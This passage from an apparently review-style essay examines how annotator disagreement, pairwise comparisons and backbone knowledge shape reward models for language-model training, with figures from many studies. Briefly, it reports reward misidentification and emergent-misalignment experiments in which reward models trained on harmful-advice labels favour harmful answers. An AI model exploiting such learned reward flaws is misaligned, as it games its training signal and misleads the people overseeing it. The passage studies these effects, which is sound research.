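Experts tend to agree more on whether something is correct than on how much it matters. The physicians' chance-corrected agreement was 0.60 on whether an answer was right and 0.21 on how difficult a question was. For the scientists, the difference appears in raw agreement but not in kappa, probably because they judged most comments correct, which makes kappa unstable. A different chance correction, less sensitive to this imbalance, gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

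Agreement also depends on the subject. For the research reports, kappa was 0.50 on law and regulation, 0.48 on science and technology, 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. But a technical subject doesn't guarantee agreement. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 comments on computer code into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 48% to 75%. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts answered multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.34.

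High agreement also doesn't mean that annotators noticed the flaws. In the labelling model, two annotators who never notice a flaw (d = 0) and nearly always prefer the flawed response's style (s = 0.9) will agree 82% of the time, but only 10% of their labels will be right.

### Error or difference of judgement

Two experts may disagree because at least one missed something, or because they saw the same things and valued them differently. One way to tell is to give them more information, time or structure and see whether they converge. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), experts ranked pieces of code over several rounds, and their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.74 to 0.85 and then 0.93. The researchers encouraged consensus, so some experts may have deferred to others instead of noticing more. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) split legal answers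 into separate points for experts to assess one by one, and agreement on correctness improved by 11%.

Missing information is a common cause of disagreement in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed about 61,000 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's response met a stated criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where a separate panel had marked the prompt as ambiguous or lacking context, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The rate was almost the same, 13.4%, where the prompt was clear but the medical evidence was uncertain. Physicians apparently disagree more often when they have to guess the patient's situation, but not when they judge how a response deals with an open medical question.

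Better prompts would remove only part of this disagreement, because the panel's categories explained just 3.4% of the variation. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few careless physicians weren't responsible either. Most of the variation depended on the particular case, and no physician judged the same case twice, so the study can't separate stable differences of opinion from momentary lapses. Annotators for *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, did repeat earlier comparisons at least two weeks later, and their preferences were stable.

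Some experts disagree consistently because they apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on eight scales after a joint training session. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least on responses about ADHD.

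Reliability was lowest for whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both noticed the same things in the responses but applied different standards. Averaging their scores matches neither standard, and asking more psychiatrists would show how common each standard is, but not which one to use.

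Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such conflicts. A written rule could, by stating whether the reminder is required. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from the evaluation company Forum AI, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) report chance-corrected agreement of 0.69 to 0.83 between pairs of experts who applied written standards to AI answers about the news. When experts still disagree, the company consults a larger group and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. The labels then reflect a decision made by whoever wrote the standard or by the majority. Settling disagreements this way may be reasonable for a safety policy, but it isn't evidence that the other experts were mistaken.

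With code, researchers can rule out many errors in advance. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, showed 73 experienced programmers nearly 3,000 pairs of snippets designed to both work but differ in, for example, how many comments they contained. For one short program, one programmer strongly preferred the heavily commented version and two others the sparsely commented one. All three could be right, because the best amount of commenting depends on who will read the code.

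Ordinary preference data contain both kinds of disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found conflicting preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, another public dataset. They classified the causes by hand in a small sample from each, allowing a conflict to have several causes. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the sampled conflicts in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response contributed to 14% and 24%. The researchers point out that an error can divide annotators because only some of them notice it or because they disagree about how serious it is.

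### Whether to hire experts

The main argument for experts is that they notice more. In the labelling model, at s = 0.8, raising d from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the share of right labels from 44% to 68%, and a majority vote becomes more accurate than a single label rather than less. Goldfarb and colleagues, drawing on psychological research, say expertise is reliable only when the field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Many medical diagnoses meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasts don't.

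Even so, experts miss some errors that they could verify. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI system's scores for 12 teaching videos. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points out of five, choosing only cases that a viewer could verify from the video. The experts gave a random altered score a lower agreement rating than a random correct one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They knew that the system could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. The study is small, with 26 altered scores.

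Expert labelling is also slow and expensive. At an hour per comparison, as in *GDPval*, labelling a dataset the size of HelpSteer3 once would take about 40,000 hours. A developer might save money by having experts write down their criteria for others to apply, but experts can't always state the criteria they use. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. This may partly reflect the editing technique, and the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalisations.

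Expertise is also narrow, but there is little direct evidence of how much this affects labels. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when judging cases in their own specialty. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician was assigned, and they consider the test too weak to rule out an effect.

Judging some responses takes more knowledge than any one expert has. For example, a plan for a clinical trial may involve medicine, law and statistics, and have a serious flaw in one of those fields. Suppose each of three experts has an 80% chance of noticing a flaw in their own field and a 10% chance of noticing one in another field, and that s is 0.8. The relevant expert will label the pair correctly 84% of the time and each of the others 28% of the time, so a majority vote will be right only about 42% of the time. If the three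 share their findings before choosing, the chance that at least one has noticed the flaw is 84%. Their joint label will be right about 87% of the time if the others accept the finding and the group goes by style when nobody finds a flaw.

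## What a single score can recover from comparisons

Even if annotators noticed every flaw, a reward model trained on their choices could fail to capture part of what they value. Each label records only which response the annotator preferred, and the reward model has to give a response the same score regardless of who judges it or which response it is compared with.

### What comparisons determine

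Most analyses assume that annotators choose according to hidden scores and examine how well training recovers those scores. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead. If a dataset contains many comparisons of responses A and B to one prompt, its only information about people's preference between them is the share of comparisons that A won. They call the full set of these shares, one for each pair, the conditional preference distribution.

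A single score can reproduce the shares only if every response has a positive number h such that

odds of A beating B = h(A) / h(B)

The score is then the logarithm of h, so the odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, each at odds of 2 to 1, then A must beat C at odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. If annotators instead split evenly between A and C, no set of scores fits all three results.

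Training still produces scores in that case. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimizing the usual loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often they occur. When all three pairs in the example are equally common, the closest fit wrongly predicts that A beats B 56% of the time, B beats C 56% and A beats C 61%. If nobody had compared A with C, the fit would match the other two pairs exactly but predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. The scores therefore depend on which responses developers chose to compare as well as on what annotators think of them.

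This kind of misfit is hard to see in real preference data because a response in a training set typically takes part in only one comparison, which leaves no chains of odds to check. The response's score then comes almost entirely from what the reward model has learned about similar responses. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with public leaderboards, one of which had ranked 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons.

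Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a single score will fit: draw the chosen response from one source and the rejected response from another, independently. The score that training recovers is then

log (chance that the first source writes the response / chance that the second source writes it)

This guarantee does not cover quality. In the earlier example, the larger model always supplied the chosen response and used bold text more often (80% against 30%). A reward model whose only input is whether a response uses bold text will fit that data perfectly by scoring bold responses 2.2 higher than plain ones.

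Two properties of the data affect how quickly training finds the right order. One is the margin, or the gap between two responses' scores, because a small error is less likely to reverse their order when the gap is large. The other is connectivity, which measures how tightly the training pairs constrain the score differences relevant to the test responses. Connectivity is low when two reward models could agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test responses. In simulations, connectivity fell when the rejected responses were either very easy or very hard to tell from good ones.

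Pukdee and colleagues tried this on real data by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all the models on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset labelled by a language model, but took the test labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
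| SHP (Reddit comments) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The Reddit data had the smallest margins but did better than the two datasets with many safety comparisons, whose pairs are less informative about general-purpose responses. Connectivity doesn't fully explain the results, since PKU-SafeRLHF is much less connected than HH-RLHF but did slightly better. The comparison also covers only four datasets.

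### When correctness and tone go together

A score can also fit the data exactly when the data don't determine which qualities it rewards. In the earlier reward model with two weights, let w₁ now be the weight on correctness and w₂ the weight on a confident tone. Suppose that in every pair one response is both correct and confident and the other is neither. The margin is then always w₁ + w₂. If annotators choose the correct, confident response 88% of the time, the weights must add up to about 2, but they could be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3, and more pairs of the same kind won't narrow down the individual weights.

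Training will settle on some pair of weights anyway. With the common penalty on large squared weights, the two will come out equal, and the model will give a hesitant correct answer the same score as a confident wrong one. To learn the separate weights, developers need pairs in which the two features come apart:

| Additional pair | Margin |
|---|---|
| Correct and hesitant against wrong and confident | w₁ − w₂ |
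| Correct against wrong, both confident | w₁ |
| Confident against hesitant, both correct | w₂ |

Any one of these kinds of pair is enough to determine the weights. For example, if annotators choose the hesitant correct answer over the confident wrong one 62% of the time, w₁ − w₂ is 0.5, so the weights are 1.25 and 0.75. This assumes that the two effects add. If a confident tone has a larger effect when the answer is correct, developers need several of these kinds of pair.

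Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. Their condition, latent positivity, requires every combination of the relevant features to have some chance of appearing in the data. Perfect correlation between features violates it, and strong correlation makes the weights hard to estimate. They tested this with UltraFeedback's ratings of truthfulness and instruction following. They generated labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction following three quarters, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training pairs.

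| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar pairs would have seen almost no harm. The gap between the columns is already nearly five points at zero correlation, so some of it has another cause, but the rest grows with the correlation. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term *reward misidentification* for this result, in which a learned reward has low test error but leads to poor behaviour once a policy optimizes it.

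The people who write the prompts can also introduce a confound. In HH-RLHF, annotators judging helpfulness wrote ordinary requests, while annotators judging harmlessness wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave their reward models the goal behind each label as an input, then tested them on the helpfulness goal with harmful prompts and the harmlessness goal with ordinary prompts. Accuracy was just under 55% for all three designs, including one built to ignore the type of prompt. The more elaborate designs helped only when the training data contained some of these combinations of goal and prompt.

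For this reason Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want developers to control the features of responses deliberately, for instance by editing a response to change only its tone. Pukdee and colleagues warn that creating the chosen response by editing the rejected one strongly violates their guarantee's assumption that the two are independent. These recommendations are compatible because independence is sufficient but not necessary for a single score to fit, and an edited pair is the most direct way to isolate a weight. However, a dataset of only edited pairs would never compare responses that differ in many ways at once, so developers would need ordinary pairs as well.

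### One score for many annotators

Suppose that 90% of annotators choose a correct answer over an attractive flawed one 40% of the time, perhaps because they often miss the flaw, and the other 10% choose it 90% of the time. The correct answer wins

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45%

of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted to the pooled labels will score the flawed answer 0.2 higher. With these two groups, the correct answer comes out ahead only if the well-informed group makes up more than 20% of annotators.

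Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of being preferred to another response picked at random. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

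A Borda count can give the highest score to a response that loses a majority vote to another. Suppose A beats both B and C in 51% of comparisons, while B beats C in 99%. A wins every majority vote, but B gets the highest score because it wins 74% of its comparisons on average. B's lead depends on including C, which B beats more reliably than A does.

The Borda count also ignores how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, with a utility of −1, while the remaining 20% have low incomes and get a utility of 10 from it. Mentioning the grant is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but it loses 80% of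 comparisons. If low-income students got a utility of only 1, mentioning it would be worse on average, by 0.6, but the labels would be the same. No method of training on those labels can therefore give the right answer in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the problem is general.

Pooling does little damage when the differences between annotators resemble random noise. If hidden context adds independent random noise from the same distribution to the value of each response, the learned scores rank responses by their average value. This assumption may fit careless mistakes, but it doesn't fit a flaw that most annotators miss or a benefit that only some users need.

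As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a range of scores for each response. When they trained one on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels alone, differences between the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the two combined, and this lower figure correctly indicated that a hidden factor was affecting the labels. They also tried a more cautious method, scoring each response by the bottom of its range to penalize responses on which the two goals conflicted. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower.

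A range of scores shows that annotators disagree but not why. If every annotator chose the correct answer 45% of the time, they would produce the same labels for that pair as the two groups above. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just choices between two. Even a developer who identified the groups would need outside evidence, such as a gold label, to learn that the 10% were right.

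### Preferences that form a cycle

Pooling can also produce preferences that no ranking fits. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. By symmetry, the closest Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. One person's choices can also form a cycle if they judge one pair on accuracy and another on tone. Language models' choices form cycles too, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that these may also come from mixing several consistent rankings.

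Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycles. They also prove that, with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The second result assumes that annotators' rankings are drawn at random from a broad family, which suits matters of taste better than questions with a right answer. A single cycle among thousands of responses may also do little harm.

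Nash learning from human feedback avoids the restriction. It trains a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which will win, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. For the cycle above, that policy gives each response a third of the time. But when a majority prefers one response to every alternative, the policy gives only that response unless a penalty keeps it close to the starting model. In the earlier example, it would always give the flawed answer, which wins 55% of comparisons.

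Nash learning does lose less of the average value to users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average value and the value a method achieves. They assume that each user chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, with values between 0 and 1 multiplied by a factor β that sets how reliably choices follow values. Given one comparison per user, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is

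(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

and Nash learning reaches it with enough data. At β = 1, where a user picks the best possible response over the worst 73% of the time, this is 1.08. At β = 10, where the user almost never errs, it is 5. More reliable choices are therefore worse for this purpose, because a user who always picks the preferred response gives no sign of how strong the preference is. For large β, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as high, and a limit on drift from the starting model can make it far higher, depending on which pairs annotators compare.

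Developers can do better if they know something about their users. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that can respond differently to different groups. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Giving each group what it likes makes sense for coffee, but with the correct and flawed answers, it would mean giving 90% of people the flawed one.

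### What rankings leave out

Such losses can occur even when people agree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) assumes a single standard of quality, unlimited comparisons and no labelling mistakes. It treats post-training as a choice among strategies that the pretrained model already has, such as answering directly or checking each step. The model can't always identify which strategy suits a prompt, so it has to use the same one for many prompts. The choice then resembles an election in which the prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates.

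The following case has the same structure as one of theirs. The model can't tell three prompts apart, and the numbers show how good a response each strategy produces.

| Prompt | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |

C is the best strategy overall, although it doesn't give the best response to any prompt. A beats B on two of the three prompts and also beats C on two, so it has the highest Borda count, and RLHF would choose it. Now suppose C's values were 0.1 on every prompt. The comparisons would come out the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the best strategy. An algorithm given only comparisons must do the same thing in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

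The potential loss grows with the number of strategies. Take 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of prompts that the model can't tell apart. Strategy 1 gives the best responses in group 1, strategy 2 in group 2, and so on up to ten, and the other strategies always come in the same order. Whatever the algorithm makes of these rankings, the trained model must use at least one of the ten strategies no more than 10% of the time. Say this is strategy 7. The rankings are compatible with strategy 7 being worth 1 in group 7 and every other strategy almost nothing there, while in the other groups all strategies are worth about 0.01. Always using strategy 7 would then give an average of

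0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

but the trained model gets at most

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

which is less than a fifth as much. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm there is some standard of quality for which the loss is at least this severe, growing in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies.

The theorem covers the worst case, not how large the loss usually is. It also assumes that the model can't tell the prompts apart. A model that could recognise each group would use the best strategy in each, and rankings would be enough to find it. Noise in the labels could help too, since under the standard Bradley–Terry formula the share of annotators who choose a response reveals how much better it is. But Zhao and colleagues show that the worst case remains severe under a slightly different formula, where the chance of choosing a response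 is proportional to its value. We can't tell from preference data alone which formula describes people.

Strategies like C are common in reasoning. A model that backtracks, meaning that it rechecks and redoes its steps, writes longer and messier solutions to easy problems but solves some hard ones it would otherwise get wrong. It may lose most individual comparisons and still be the best policy. This seldom happens with instruction following, because a response that does what the user asked usually beats one that doesn't on the same prompt.

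To test this, Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct solutions to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human annotator, preferred the solution without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Human annotators might choose differently. Because both solutions were always correct, the test measures how much backtracking hurts a correct solution in a comparison, but it excludes problems where the solution with backtracking would have been preferred because only it was correct.

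### Ties and ratings of strength

Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is much better. If a difference of less than 0.25 counts as a tie in the three-prompt case, C ties with A on prompts 1 and 2 and beats it on prompt 3, so C wins overall. In the version where C is worth only 0.1, A beats C twice and ties once, so A wins overall. Both results are right, but only because the threshold fits the values in these examples. The method works best when a response more or less either succeeds or fails, as a solution to a mathematics problem does, and it discards small differences in style.

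Another option is to ask how much better one response is than another. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the worst-case loss below a fixed factor with few such ratings, whose number grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Sun and colleagues doubt that a reward model needs to measure strength at all, because putting responses in the right order is enough to pick the best one. That is true for best-of-N on a single prompt, but not when a training step improves the responses to some prompts and worsens the responses to others, because the order within each prompt doesn't show whether the gains outweigh the losses.

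Whitfill and Slocum (2025) found in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that such exchanges occur. During a DPO run, the loss fell on average but rose on 27% of the prompts they tracked. They give the example of two pairs of responses, one where the worse response has an obvious spelling mistake and one where it contains dangerous medical advice. If nearly every annotator picks the better response in both pairs, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both the same large margin.

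Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators what they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Amounts of money are comparable between prompts, unlike five-point ratings, and the annotators reported that the question added only 6% to 10% to the time per pair. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity being predicted, but it shows that the amounts contain consistent information that the choices lack. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark itself based on preferences. By contrast, Meta's Llama 3 team dropped a coarser measure of preference strength.

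An annotator who doesn't recognise the medical advice as dangerous, however, will offer nothing to have it removed.

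## What trained reward models detect when tested

A reward model may miss a flaw that annotators caught. It may also penalize one that most of them missed, because its backbone was trained on far more text than any annotator has read. Researchers can test what a trained reward model detects by giving it response pairs with gold labels and counting how often the right response gets the higher score. They can also edit one feature of a response, such as its length, and see whether the score changes, or analyse the internal features that the last layer uses to compute the score.

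### One right response among four

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that real users asked chatbots. In every domain except ties, the reward model scores one right response and three wrong ones, and gets credit only if the right one scores highest, so guessing scores 25%. The last column gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in their published ranking.

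| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | What fixed the gold label | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | The altered prompt that produced it | 98.4 |
| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request it should decline | Written rubrics and a manual check | 96.7 |
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a factual error | Two language models that had to agree | 84.6 |
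| Ties | 102 | It isn't one of several right answers | The researchers, by hand | 81.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Its answer is wrong | A majority vote and a manual check | 77.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A small program | 66.3 |

The top reward model on the leaderboard averages 84.1. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still listed it first in March 2026.

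The ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training would push a language model to prefer "green" over "red" as strongly as a correct answer over an incorrect one.

The domains aren't equally difficult. The correct response to every safety prompt is the one that doesn't comply, so a reward model that always ranked refusals highest would score 100 on safety. For factuality, some of the wrong responses came from models instructed to include subtle errors. One of them includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test cricket, which is probably easier to spot than a wrong date. If both language models that set the labels missed an error, the benchmark could count a false response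 as accurate.

Even so, across 113 reward models, the average score had a correlation of 0.87 with results on other tasks when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. Factuality was the most predictive domain. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results less well, as reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models.

### Knowledge from the labels and from the backbone

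A reward model's backbone may have learned facts in pretraining, and its training labels may not have come from people, so a high factuality score doesn't show that human preferences taught the model to recognize facts. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, which lets us compare some of these sources. These are their best results for three backbones, each trained on two different datasets.

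| Backbone | Training data | Factuality | Mathematics | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 74.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 62.9 | 60.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 63.9 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5 | 66.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6 | 71.6 | 83.4 |

Using Tulu data instead of Skywork data raised factuality by 9 to 13 points on every backbone, so the training data clearly matter. But GPT-4o made all 270,000 of the judgements used as Tulu labels. The gain suggests that a reward model can learn accuracy from a language model's judgements, but it isn't evidence about learning from human ones. The Tulu dataset is also more than three times as large as the Skywork one and has different prompts and responses. Some of the gain may come from mistakes that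 GPT-4o shares with the models that labelled the benchmark.

Mathematics scores depended more on the backbone model. The small Qwen model trained on Skywork data outperformed a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 69.9. Qwen's chat models are themselves strong at mathematics.

Other comparisons keep the data fixed and change only the backbone. When Malik and colleagues combined both datasets, moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion one raised factuality from 74.3 to 81.3. Starting from the 8-billion model before it was trained as an assistant, rather than after, lowered scores by 22 points on ties and about 7 on safety and on focus, but by only 2 on factuality and less than 1 on mathematics. This fits the idea that the factual knowledge comes largely from pretraining.

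In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained seven reward models on the same 26 million pairs. Factuality scores rose from 58.2 with the smallest Qwen3 backbone (0.6 billion parameters) to 79.8 with the largest (8 billion). Since the labels were identical, they can't explain the difference on their own. The larger backbone may have had more prior knowledge, but it may also have learned more from the same labels.

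*Emergent misalignment* experiments, in which narrow training on bad examples changes a model's behaviour much more widely, separate the two sources more clearly. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs from one domain, with labels that favoured harmful advice. After training on medical pairs, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored the harmful response higher in 97% of legal pairs, and in 86% of pairs from all the domains it hadn't trained on. A thousand medical pairs contain almost no information about which legal advice is harmful, so the backbone must already have represented much of that difference, and the labels determined which side of it to reward. Claude wrote the test pairs, though, so some of the transfer may reflect a style the harmful responses shared.

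If accuracy works the same way, annotators only need to favour accurate responses where they notice a difference, and the backbone may extend the pattern to errors they would have missed. It could extend a preference for confident or polished answers just as widely.

A reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every item in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had given its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked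 words about achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than those built on Gemma.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even that many didn't close the gap between either model and Qwen. One-word answers are an unusual test, but they isolate differences that the labels can't have caused.

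Human preferences can be only partly predicted from a language model's internal states. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained small classifiers (probes) on the internal states of a frozen language model to pick the preferred response in the HH-RLHF dataset. A linear probe was right 61.5% of the time and a small neural network 64.9%, compared with 51.8% for always picking the longer response. Noisy labels would also lower these accuracies.

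An earlier version of the study reported 95.2% accuracy. The test always put the preferred response first, and the classifier had learned to favour the first response. When Kirin reversed the order, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%.

### Who labelled the leading model's data

People labelled only a small part of the preference data used to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Their first stage covered about one million pairs, including all the pairs that already had human labels. In this stage, annotators checked some labels, and language models labelled other pairs using the annotators' decisions on similar pairs as examples.

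The second stage, which supplied most of the 26 million pairs, involved no human annotators. A pair stayed in the dataset if its existing label matched the output of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, language models judged the pair. Human judgements influenced these labels only indirectly, through the examples and the reward models trained on the first stage.

Unusually, the annotators also had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code. To measure how much this helped, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three comparable samples, each with a different kind of help, then trained a reward model on each sample.

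| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on what the user wanted and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The first condition is closest to ordinary preference data, and its gain may be due to chance, because reward models trained on the three samples already differed by up to 0.6 points before the new labelling. The gain from the full procedure is too large to be due to chance, so much of it must have come from the notes and tools. The averages don't show how much of the gain was in factual accuracy. In a separate comparison, labels from language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

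Many of the original public labels seem to have been wrong. For an experimental version of the 8-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues took pairs that their procedure had discarded, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and added the pairs to the training data. This raised the RewardBench 2 average from 84.1 to 86.5, with gains of 3.3 points on factuality and 5.5 on mathematics.

### Changing one feature at a time

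A reward model can score well on benchmarks by favoring style, because style usually goes along with quality. To separate the two, researchers edit a response's style without changing its substance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair if such an edit reverses the model's ranking but would not change people's preference.

RM-Bench applies this idea to formatting and detail. In its hard pairs, the wrong response is more elaborate than the correct one. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model from 2024 ranked 88.9% of the easy pairs correctly but only 42.1% of the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. It ranked 71.9% correctly when the styles matched, so it could detect correctness to some extent, but style usually outweighed correctness when the two conflicted.

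Length is the best-known shortcut. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, one about as long as the wrong answer and one nearly three times as long. An older reward model scored the short correct answer above the wrong one no more often than chance, but usually scored the long correct answer above it. Testing the model only on pairs where the correct answer was longer would have made its preference for length look like an ability to judge mathematics.

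Several newer models had the opposite fault and were more likely to rank the correct answer below the wrong one if the correct answer was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Similar edits showed that all five reward models tested penalized expressions of uncertainty, even in wrong answers. They also raised or lowered a response's score depending on how closely its style resembled that of particular language models.

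### What reward models memorize

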